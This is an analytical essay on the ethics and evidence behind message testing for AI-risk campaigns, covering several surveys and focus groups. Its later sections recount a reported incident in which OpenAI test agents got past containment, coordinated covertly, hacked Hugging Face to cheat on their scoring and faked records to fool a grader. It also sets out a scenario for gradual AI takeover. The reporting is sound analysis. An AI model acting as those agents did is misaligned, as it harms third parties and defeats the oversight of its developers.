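Some experts on communicating evidence think agencies shouldn't choose messages by uptake. In *Five Rules for Evidence Communication* (2020), Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues make their first rule to inform and not persuade. The others are to offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and prepare people for misinformation they are likely to see. They think experts risk their credibility when they try to sell a conclusion, and should instead try to deserve trust and leave the decision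 to their audience.

This standard is hard to meet. Telling patients that a flu shot is reserved for them does not meet it, because the message gives no information about the shot's benefits or side effects. Even the FDA's second set of warnings would only partly meet it, since they say what smoking causes but not how large the risks are.

Many people in public health reply that informing isn't their job, or isn't all of it. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, wrote in 2007 that the main aim of tobacco regulation is "not to promote informed choice but rather to discourage consumption". They have a good case. Judge Rogers cites figures showing that more than 80% of adult smokers were addicted by the age of eighteen, and that half of those will die early because of it. Those smokers didn't weigh the evidence as adults and decide to smoke. Tobacco companies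 also spent about $12.5 billion on advertising and promotion in 2006, so an agency that only laid out the facts would leave persuasion to the companies. Persuading people to get vaccinated has a further justification, because people who refuse vaccines can infect others.

This reply shows that a health agency may try to change what people do, but it does much less to show which methods the agency may use. An agency can tax cigarettes, open a clinic on Saturdays or pay people to get vaccinated, and all of these change the choice people face. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* cites a Swedish trial in which a payment of $24 raised vaccination by 4.2 percentage points. Everyone who took the money knew why the government was offering it. A misleading message instead changes what people believe about the choice, and a duty to reduce disease doesn't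 obviously permit that when other means are available.

Blastland and colleagues' rule is most convincing for organisations that people consult to find out what is true, such as the bodies that review medical evidence. If those organisations start choosing their words by what increases uptake, people have nowhere else to check the facts. A clinic that reminds patients about an appointment doesn't present itself as a neutral source, so it can reasonably say "please get your flu shot" as persuasively as it likes, as long as what it says is true.

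### What carries over to warnings about AI

AI groups could easily adopt the better methods. They could write down their selection rule before they see the results, as the FDA did, and question people again after two weeks. They could measure trust as well as support, as Petersen and colleagues did. Judge Rogers's argument about emotion also applies, since a true account of an AI system doing something dangerous may frighten people and still inform them. A picture of a frightened child beside that account would be no better than the picture of the crying woman, even if it tested well.

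The FDA could take its main claims from the Surgeon General and test only how to convey them. AI groups have no similarly agreed source for the claim that AI threatens human extinction. The Fifth Circuit treats a factual statement as controversial if its truth is unsettled or its subject is at the centre of a live political dispute, and a warning of extinction plausibly meets both conditions. That definition limits what the government can make companies print, and a campaign group is free to say controversial things. But nobody can mark "AI will cause extinction" correct in a quiz, as they could "smoking causes bladder cancer", so a group could only quiz people on smaller claims, such as what researchers said in a survey.

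The FDA's two main measures, new information and self-reported learning, would be particularly bad for testing messages about AI risk. Claims about AI are new to most people, so almost any alarming sentence, even a false one, would score well on both.

Health agencies also have a public mandate. Congress ordered the FDA to put pictures on cigarette packs, the public and the tobacco industry commented on its drafts, and judges have repeatedly stopped it from going ahead. It lost in Georgia for withholding data. Groups that warn about AI don't need permission to speak, but they have no official duty to change people's behaviour, and no court will check their evidence before they publish. They could voluntarily accept some of the same scrutiny by inviting critics to comment before a campaign starts and by releasing the drafts they rejected and their test data, which a small group could post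 online in an afternoon.

The last difference is who benefits. Someone who gets a flu shot is better protected that winter, so even a patient who learned that nobody had really saved her a dose might not mind. Someone who supports a law on AI after reading a leaflet benefits only if the danger is real and the law reduces it, and she is supposed to judge both of those questions for herself. An AI group therefore can't excuse a misleading sentence by saying it was for the reader's own good, because that assumes the answers.

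## Surveys that ranked AI harms by how well they mobilise people

Groups that want stricter laws on AI have started testing which AI harms make people most willing to act. Extinction came last in the two best-known tests. The researchers behind the first test advise campaigners to talk instead about harms that are already happening or close, such as lost jobs and children hurt by chatbots. But many of these campaigners mainly fear extinction. If they follow the advice, their supporters could misunderstand the danger or the campaign's purpose.

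### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to explain why warnings of extinction had made headlines without producing a popular movement. They came from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to involve the public in AI policy.

An October 2025 survey showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI to find out which would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person completed 15 MaxDiff rounds, with four messages in each round.

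Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also scored very well, and the scores of the three messages on that theme varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well. People were more likely to reject the messages about inequality and mental health, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public. A MaxDiff test can't show that, because its scores only compare messages with one another. If messages about jobs raised support for a law by five points and messages about extinction raised it by three, the extinction messages would still lose most comparisons.

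The paper's abstract also says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". In the detailed results, most groups ranked it last or second to last, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary for people who may never read the paper, repeats the abstract's claim.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. People disliked one mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," so much that without it the theme's average would have risen to zero, the middle of the scale. Recruiting more people wouldn't solve this. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the researchers know quite precisely how Americans felt about the three extinction messages, but much less about how they would feel about three others.

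The researchers didn't collect most of the information needed to judge whether the winning messages mislead people. They didn't check whether people understood the messages or what they believed about AI after reading them. They also had no control group and didn't record whether anyone took any action, so the scores reflect people's impressions of what would move them. Surveys can measure more than this. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured factual knowledge about AI and automation as well as signatures on real petitions at Change.org.

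The paper itself gives a reason to doubt that the most compelling theme is the one that gets people to act. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that extinction did poorly because people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people respond to AI in these ways. The first reason fits their results badly, since people in their focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves, and the children theme still did well. The third seems more plausible, since a parent can imagine a chatbot harming her child much more easily than an AI system taking over the world.

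In a footnote, they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the extinction message. Nothing in their test supports this. It is also a risky belief for campaigners, because they have little reason to offer arguments if they think the public can't follow them.

### Stories "regardless of how common they may be"

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. It explains why flying can feel more dangerous in the week after a plane crash, although the risk has hardly changed.

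Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose suicide, after long conversations with a chatbot, was in the news in August 2025. They say the availability heuristic leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may really be. In the next sentence they recommend vivid stories of real harms, "regardless of how common they may be", to make AI matter more in politics. Later they write that campaigners "must use" the heuristic.

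These researchers thought about what readers would infer, whereas an ordinary campaigner who tells a sad true story can say that she never did. They identified a mistake that readers were likely to make and then recommended the method that causes it. Gorin's Dr. Rasmussin did much the same when he told his patient the death rate because he knew how it would affect her.

The accounts of manipulation disagreed about Mara, the imaginary advocate who chose a clear and true sentence because it tested well, but they come much closer to agreeing here. A campaigner who wants readers to overestimate the number of deaths is manipulating them on Noggle's account, because she is leading them away from what she believes. If she merely doesn't care whether they overestimate it, Klenk would still call her manipulative, and "regardless" is a fair summary of the carelessness he has in mind.

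The mistake can also do harm. A mother who thinks chatbots often drive teenagers to suicide may take one away from a lonely son who was benefiting from it. A legislator who thinks so may neglect a more common harm that has no identifiable victim.

The researchers have a good reply, though. They recommend stories as a way to raise AI's salience, meaning how high people rank it among the problems politicians should deal with. They don't tell anyone to claim that these deaths are common. And a single death can be a strong reason for a law even if such deaths are very rare. If a chatbot encouraged one suicidal teenager, it is reasonable to ask whether the company tested for this before releasing it, because a great many others use the same software. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes because two were enough to suggest a fault in every aircraft of that type.

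A story can also correct the inattention of people who were paying too little attention, which Noggle's account allows. A campaigner may doubt that these people would read a table of statistics.

This defence works for readers who take the story as evidence of a fault in the product. It doesn't cover readers who support the law because they now think thousands of children have died, and counting only signatures doesn't distinguish the two groups. It also matters which belief the story corrects. If the campaigner's complaint is that people underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, making them overestimate the number of suicides gives them a second false belief without correcting the first.

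*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in an experiment with 1,794 people, stories about individual victims raised concern about AI more than statistical ones did. The researchers had ChatGPT draft the stories, then edited them to keep length and tone the same. They decline to say whether raising concern is good, and mention that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power.

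The MaxDiff test supports the advice less well. For jobs and children, messages that stated a risk did better than what Trippenbach and colleagues call "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling", and the unpopular line about the therapist was also a story. This doesn't refute the advice, because a one-line anecdote isn't comparable to news reports about a real boy. But the advice rests mainly on older psychology and on Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 along with searches for AI suicide. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting interest.

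A campaign could find out whether its story misleads people by testing two versions. One group reads about the boy. Another reads the same account with an added sentence, such as "Newspapers have reported a small number of deaths like this one, and nobody knows how many there have been." Both groups then say how common they think such deaths are and whether they support the law. If support is about the same in both groups, it doesn't depend on people misjudging how common the deaths are, and the campaign can print the extra sentence without losing support. If support is much lower in the second group, much of the first group's support came from people who had misjudged this.

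### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 to find out which AI harms move people from concern to action. Environmental damage ranked first. The lab reports this result in *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, a ZNetwork article for climate campaigners and their funders.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
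|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| What they read | Short messages on six themes | Arguments about eleven harms |
| Outcome measure | Which message was most and least compelling | Willingness to act |
| First | Jobs | Environmental damage |
| Last | Existential risk | Human extinction |

The two results don't contradict each other, because neither survey tested the harm that ranked first in the other. Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental messages. Social Change Lab tested an argument about damage to human relationships, which scored 38 on an index where environmental damage scored 100, but none specifically about children and chatbots.

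Job losses, which both tests included, came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British one, even though they are the harm people most often mention unprompted. The tests differed in country, date and text, any of which could explain the gap. The outcome measure probably matters too. People can find a warning about their job very compelling and still not know what to do about it, and the Americans in the focus groups talked this way.

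Environmental damage from AI gives people something local to act on. A data centre needs a planning application, a water permit and a vote by local politicians, so opponents can attend a meeting and complain to the people deciding. Gallup found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Harms like this will tend to score well on a test of willingness to act, whether or not they are the worst ones. The risk of human extinction has no equivalent local approval process, so a person who is terrified of it may sensibly say that she can't think of anything to do.

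The most effective topic in the lab's data also depended on the outcome measured. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. So, from the same trial, a group could choose to talk about water to get people to act, weapons to make them see a threat, or warfare to make them worry about extinction.

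The warfare result suggests that people need to see how AI could kill them before they take existential risk seriously. But the warfare example may also have worked by giving them the wrong idea of the risk. Someone who has just read about drones may imagine armed robots, which are mostly not what researchers who worry about losing control of AI have in mind. Asking people how they imagined the catastrophe would have shown whether they had understood the danger or replaced it with a more familiar one.

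Random assignment makes this trial better evidence than the MaxDiff test about what the arguments do. Anger was the emotion most closely associated with willingness to act, more so than fear or anxiety. This doesn't show that campaigners could increase willingness to act by making people angry, because the lab randomly assigned only the arguments. People who were already inclined to protest may get angry more easily when they read about a company's misdeeds.

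More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is a better sign of commitment than a rating. Choosing a message, though, depends on how much that share differed between arguments. If the lab split its participants evenly, about 315 people read each argument, and the signature rates for two arguments would need to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The order in the middle of the ranking may therefore not mean much. Extinction's last place is harder to dismiss because extinction also came last in the American test.

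The lab planned from the start to measure mobilisation rather than understanding. Its funding request on Manifund, a website where people fund research projects, listed behavioural intentions and actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The request also named the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors, and that fund has since put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. The lab's article asks climate donors to fund the cause that did best in its own trial, so other researchers should be able to check the arguments and the data. None of this shows that anyone skewed the result, and the lab registered its plans in advance.

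### What FrameWorks counted as a misconception

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how wording affects public thinking, came closer to testing comprehension. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its researchers judged wordings partly by whether they corrected mistakes about AI. They began with a pilot survey of 250 people on how the public defines AI, because their earlier research had found that most people had little idea what it is or how it works. They then used survey experiments, focus groups, and interviews before and after people read an explanation.

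They recommend defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. People who read this definition were more likely to reject the ideas that AI is always accurate and that it is becoming conscious. Other explanations made people less likely to think that AI is unbiased or works without human involvement. These findings concern what people believe about AI rather than how much a text moved them, and neither mobilisation test recorded beliefs like these.

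FrameWorks has weaker evidence for a second definition, which adds that AI isn't aware or conscious like humans are. More people said this definition had changed their understanding than said so of any other, but Graham and Coppock's experiments show that such reports can be poor evidence of change. As well as improving understanding, FrameWorks wanted to build support for regulation and for its own view of AI as a matter of social justice.

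A bigger problem is that one of the mistakes FrameWorks wants its first definition to correct is the belief that AI is a thinking being that threatens humanity's existence. In focus groups, people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious, and FrameWorks counts this as progress.

Worrying less about AI because it isn't conscious may have been a step backwards. The main arguments that AI could escape human control don't assume that it feels anything. A chess program can beat its opponent without being aware of anything, and a system could work around an attempt to switch it off simply because being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. It is reasonable to think that AI isn't conscious, and a person who stops worrying for that reason may be right that AI won't take over, but the definition hasn't given her a reason to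 think so. Half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more, so it is hard to call the worry itself a misunderstanding.

FrameWorks is entitled to think that bias in policing and public services deserves more attention than extinction. But if its researchers had marked people's answers, they would have given credit for dropping a belief that many experts hold. A group that fears extinction could make the opposite mistake and give credit for adopting it. Both could avoid this by asking only questions whose answers people on either side would mark the same way. For example, they could ask whether the arguments about losing control of AI depend on AI being conscious, but not whether AI will take over.

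The institute warns that its own wording, which tells people that AI isn't like a human mind, might make them think AI is free of human error. It advises adding an explanation of where AI's biases come from. It also recommends its first definition with the caveat that the definition alone didn't teach people that AI can be biased. Trippenbach and colleagues gave no comparable list of mistaken beliefs that the messages about jobs and children might cause.

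### Using children's safety to get laws on catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to go beyond chatbots and children. They hope that a public angry about a boy's suicide will demand laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, with measures such as safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that a government with inspectors and testing laboratories for one kind of harm can use them for another, much as separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

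Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm material on social media, and her father's campaign helped make children's safety a national issue. The 2023 Act covers many other harms too, and ministers have kept extending it, but most of the additions still concern what people see and share online. Moving from a law about chatbots and teenagers to one about AI systems that escape human control would be a bigger step.

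The plan depends on how often a campaign about another harm also leads to protections against extinction, and neither test measured that. If it rarely does, extinction could be the better subject for this group even if it came last in every survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign about children has a 20% chance of winning a law, and that one such law in five includes serious testing of the most powerful AI systems. That campaign has a 4% chance of securing the testing. A campaign about extinction with only a 5% chance of winning a law would have a 4.5% chance if nine in ten of the laws it won included the testing.

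Whether the plan is also honest depends on what supporters think they are joining. Suppose a mother signs a petition called "Protect our children from AI chatbots", written by people who care mainly about extinction. Gorin's imaginary candidate Green also won support on popular issues to advance an unpopular one, and she seemed manipulative because she hid her purpose from people who would have rejected it.

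In the group's defence, Green's voters got climate policies most of them opposed, while the mother gets a law that would protect her son. She has no obvious reason to object if it also protects everyone else. Coalitions have always included people who want the same thing for different reasons, and nobody expects a petition to list every reason. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their strategy in a paper that anybody can read, including AI companies.

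Those are good points as long as the group and the mother want the same law, but the paper describes a case where they might not. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that a campaign could "stall at shallow interventions", and their first example is age restrictions on chatbots. They fear such measures would pacify the public without building up the government's capacity to deal with AI. But an age restriction may be what the mother wanted when she signed, so she might be satisfied with a result that the campaign's organisers consider a failure.

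Suppose a senator offers the campaign a deal. Congress will keep children off companion chatbots if the campaign drops its demand for independent audits of the largest AI models. A group that cares most about children should probably accept, but one that cares most about extinction will want to refuse, and it will cite the mother's signature as evidence of public support. She would have good reason to feel used, even though everything in the petition was true and she understood it.

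The concealed aim matters when it would change how the group uses its supporters' backing. The group can honestly campaign for the audits in the mother's name if they would clearly make chatbots safer for children too. But if it is asking for something that wouldn't help her son, such as a limit on the computing power used to train AI models, a leaflet about children misrepresents what she is supporting.

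The group also has to meet Dowding's condition and mean what it says about children. This shouldn't be hard, since most people who fear that AI will kill everyone presumably also object when it harms a child. A group could check by asking whether it would still support the law's protections for children if the rest of the law were dropped.

### What disclosure would involve

A group can be open about its worry over extinction without mentioning it first. Some campaigners who favour the plan argue only that extinction is a bad way to begin a conversation, and a group can accept that and still bring it up a few sentences later. The leaflet about chatbots could say, "We also worry that more powerful AI could escape human control, and the safety tests we want would help to prevent that." People who care only about chatbots can skip that sentence, but nobody can later say that the group hid its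 worry from them.

The petition should also list everything the group is asking for, in words that signers understand. A demand for "strong AI safeguards" would let the group decide afterwards what the signatures were for. If the group has already decided to refuse a law limited to children, it should say so before people sign. Partner organisations need to know this even more than individual signers do, because a children's charity that lends its name to the campaign also lends it parents' trust.

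Publishing the strategy in a research paper doesn't disclose it to the people being asked to sign. The mother won't read a preprint about "policy demand" before she signs a petition, and a careful reader who found it would still have to guess whether this group was following the strategy.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. In their three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI, some about catastrophic risks and others about its immediate harms or its benefits. Campaigners might have a closely related worry, that the extra sentence will distract people from the children.

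The result also counts against a common complaint from people who work on bias or surveillance, that warnings of extinction draw attention away from their subjects. At least in these experiments, people could worry about both. A few headlines were also enough to raise concern about extinction, which is evidence against the idea that the public can't engage with it at all.

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, though, and a campaign needs signatures. A mother could stay just as worried about chatbots but decide not to sign because the people asking sound like cranks. The group can find out how often this happens by randomly showing people the petition with or without the extra sentence. Suppose 300 people in 1,000 sign the short version and 270 in 1,000 sign the full one. Then about a tenth of the short version's signatures come from people who wouldn't have signed if they had read the extra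 sentence. Some would have objected to the wider aim and others would just have found it silly, but the decision was theirs either way.

A group that looks at those numbers and chooses the short version can no longer say it left the sentence out to save space. But if the difference turns out to be small, the group has very little to gain from keeping quiet and a lot to lose if a journalist finds the strategy paper.

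Disclosure might even help campaigners win wider laws later. Trippenbach and colleagues say those laws will follow only if campaigners deliberately link everyday harms to the need for broader rules. People who have never heard why a campaign about chatbots also wants audits of the largest models are unlikely to defend those audits when lobbyists try to remove them from the bill.

Two groups tried an open version of such a coalition in London in February 2026. PauseAI, which campaigns mainly on extinction, organised a march with Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer reports that some speakers warned of extinction while others talked about corporate power, and that many marchers were worried about data centres or their work as artists. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything." The march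 peaked at about 300 people, which is tiny for a London protest, but PauseAI's march the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen.

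## Focus groups that led to an AI warning built on a real incident

Trippenbach and colleagues advised campaigners to talk about nearer harms instead of extinction. In the summer of 2026, the American firm Engagious looked for a script that could mention catastrophe and still persuade people. The firm tests messages for businesses and advocacy groups, and runs the *Swing Voter Project*, monthly focus groups with Americans who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Donald Trump in 2024.

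Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, one on 28 and 29 July and one on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

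For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a story from the news. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering.

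The firm recommends making the case in this order:

1. Problems people already worry about, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident.
3. Future catastrophes, caused either by people using AI or by AI acting alone.
4. Regulation, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips.

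### How much the second round can show

Engagious gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part, so it is hard to know what "sizable" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round had 16 conservatives, and that 5 of them found the catastrophe argument convincing in July and 10 in August. If the two scripts were equally convincing, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. There was also no control group. And because people in a focus group hear each other's opinions, a researcher learns less from 16 participants than from 16 people who answer separately.

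Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. The first version's claim that AI was making people dumber did poorly with people who used AI and didn't feel any dumber. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI was dehumanising, which scored much better. In the new script, the speaker also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. That could easily have helped with conservatives, since it is harder to dismiss a speaker for sounding like Hollywood after she has acknowledged the resemblance.

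News coverage is a less likely explanation. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible. The basic facts were therefore public a week before the first round, and most people in the second round still hadn't heard them.

Researchers could separate these effects cheaply with an online panel. They could randomly assign people to hear about either the executives or the incident, with or without the line about science fiction, and then ask everyone the same questions about catastrophe and about regulation.

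The questions about regulation matter because Engagious found in the first round that people supported all six of the policies it described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that only wanted those policies had little need of a better argument about catastrophe. Frightened people may support a policy more strongly or be quicker to call their senator, but Engagious reports no evidence of this. As far as anyone can tell, the new script mainly made catastrophe seem plausible, so it matters a good deal whether the incident is a good reason to think it is.

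### Whether the script described the incident accurately

Engagious summarises the story as an OpenAI model "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging in deception". A sandbox is an isolated computer environment for running software safely. The firm had to write its script before the two most detailed accounts came out on 26 August, six days after the last session. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote one of them, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published the other, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

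The phrase "hacking others" is accurate. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but METR found that they worked out a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

"Escaping" is fair if it means the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. But someone who hears that a model escaped may imagine that it left OpenAI's computers and is now loose. The agents reached other companies' systems from inside OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI began shutting those tests down on 19 July, after a security alert.

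"Deception" needs the most explanation. The agents put a lot of effort into faking the records of what they had done, but they were trying to fool an automated program they thought would grade them. A listener will probably picture an AI lying to the people in charge of it. METR found that the agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks but rarely about how to hide from people. The clearest exceptions were a few cases where agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding labels. METR warns that its account may be too charitable, because it had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records.

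The firm's summary also leaves out the circumstances of the incident, though the full script may have included them. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack software as a test and run them without many of the safeguards on its public products. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

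These facts affect who seems to be at fault. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the story of machines going rogue distracts from the company's neglect of basic engineering. A commentary in Lawfare similarly criticizes OpenAI's first disclosure, which described neither negligence nor a badly configured sandbox. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the incident a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems will produce sooner or later, but Khlaaf thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented this one.

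In its August account, OpenAI concedes part of Khlaaf's point. In late May, some staff had noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was.

"The model escaped" and "OpenAI failed to contain the model" describe the same event, but the first makes people afraid of the machine and the second makes them angry with the company. A campaign that wants companies to be legally responsible for their systems has a reason to prefer the second, even if the first scores higher in dial tests.

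### What the incident says about catastrophe

The incident supports a fair amount of what AI safety groups have been saying. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which is evidence against the view that AI systems only do what people tell them to do. The agents cooperated for days, found previously unknown security flaws, and mostly carried on even when they recognised that the attack went beyond their task. A few refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

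On the other hand, the agents' goal was quite trivial. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. The investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. So METR's report can't show whether these agents would have hurt people to achieve their goal.

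Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, makes the strongest case for alarm in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compares the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or looked up the answers. By comparison, she writes, this incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks that if agents' ambition and cooperation made another jump of the same size, the agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it, and gradually take control of the company.

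Cotra admits that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky". A reader of her post suggests that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the system was perhaps just trying very hard to complete its task. That would still be worrying, because a system that tries hard enough may break through whatever is in its way, as these agents did for a test score.

Cotra's argument is weakest on the next jump. Two points six months apart don't establish a trend, and OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on safeguards that companies can choose to use. She would presumably reply that safeguards have to keep working against systems that get better at evading them, and that a better-hidden attempt might go undetected. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Khlaaf would discount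 this, because she thinks the company benefits from making its models look powerful.

The incident also supports some of the script's future dangers much better than others. It is most directly relevant to AI acting alone. It is somewhat relevant to people using AI to cause a catastrophe, since a criminal could deliberately direct the same hacking skills. It provides almost no evidence about people using AI to gain control over others, so a script that moves from the incident to all three dangers makes the last one look better supported than it is.

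### Reasons and borrowed trust

Engagious began its research with the idea that a script should first raise people's present concerns about AI and then "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks. This could mean that the first claims give people a reason to believe the later ones, or only that people who have agreed so far are likely to keep agreeing.

Some present harms give people a reason to worry about catastrophe. If companies released chatbots without properly checking whether they were safe for teenagers, they may also be careless with more dangerous systems. But a data centre can push up a town's electricity bills whether or not AI will ever escape human control, so a listener who agrees about the bills has learned nothing about the risk of catastrophe.

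It can still be sensible to trust a speaker more because she was right about something else. If a mechanic says your brakes are about to fail and they turn out to be worn through, you have some reason to believe him about the gearbox, because he told you something you didn't know. A campaign that learns from a survey that people worry about jobs, and then opens by saying it worries about jobs, has shown only that it knows what people worry about. Jacobs and Shapiro made the same complaint about politicians who repeat voters' words back to them.

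The test results suggest that the conservatives weren't so easily led. Engagious had this order in mind from the start, so the first script presumably used it, and conservatives still didn't believe in the catastrophe. If the second round did change their minds, hearing about a real incident seems to have made the difference.

A group could measure how much the order matters by giving all listeners the same sentences but changing the order for half of them. One half would hear about jobs and data centres first, and the other would hear about the incident and the possible catastrophes first. If many more people in the first half believed the warning about catastrophes, the difference would have to come mainly from mood, attention or trust carried over from the earlier topics. The speaker could also openly decline that trust by saying, "You may agree with us about data centres and still find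 this next part far-fetched, so here is the evidence for it."

The last step, from catastrophe to regulation, has a different problem. Some of the policies make sense even if no catastrophe is coming. Somebody who thinks an AI takeover is nonsense can still want a company to tell the authorities when its software breaks into another company. The incident also gives no reason to restrict chip exports or to give residents more say over data centres, though there may be good reasons for both. Even the case for government testing is less simple than it looks, because the agents attacked Hugging Face *during* a test, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A law that only required testing before release might not have applied.

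### Better evidence or a more frightening story

One could see the change of script as testing working the way its defenders say it should. Conservatives had good reason to discount the executives' warnings, since people who sell AI may gain from making it sound powerful. Engagious learned from the test that these warnings weren't enough and replaced them with a documented event that outsiders went on to investigate. If this happens often, more persuasive messages tend to be more accurate, and audiences make campaigns more honest by being hard to convince.

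The incident is much easier to check than the executives' statements about catastrophe, which listeners had no way to verify. But unlike those statements, it isn't directly about catastrophe, so somebody has to supply an argument that connects the two, such as Cotra's. A script that omits the argument relies on listeners to imagine the connection.

The less flattering view is that Engagious found the most frightening true story available. People's horror would raise the dial whether or not the story was good evidence. After hearing the second script, which mentioned Hollywood, people brought up *The Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious thinks the films gave them a familiar reference point. But in the first two, machines turn on humanity, whereas the agents in July were trying to pass a test. *2001* is closer, since its computer kills astronauts partly to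 protect its mission. If people went home thinking about the Terminator, they had the wrong idea of the danger, and readers of the British text about AI in warfare may have had the wrong idea too. Asking the focus groups "Why did the agents attack the other company?" would have shown how many people had misunderstood.

Engagious's approach fits the first view better. The firm found that one argument had failed and wrote another around a highly relevant event that happened to be in the news, rather than testing ten frightening stories and keeping the worst. But in describing its work, the firm doesn't say what it would have done if a bloodier and less relevant story had come along in August instead, and on Klenk's account of manipulation, whether the firm was manipulative depends on the answer.

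Campaigners who use the script now can also check it against the published investigations, which Engagious couldn't do in August. They could say, for example: "In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into another company's systems, mainly to find out how to cheat on the test. OpenAI was running them without many of its usual safeguards." This wording is still alarming, and a group could test it against the version with "escaping" and "deception". If it persuades far fewer people, much of the "sizable" effect probably came from what listeners had wrongly imagined.

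### Whether the optimistic script was a fair opponent

Engagious also played people a "techno-optimistic" script and reports that it contained "a wide variety of weak arguments". People didn't believe its promises about longer lives, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or become an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

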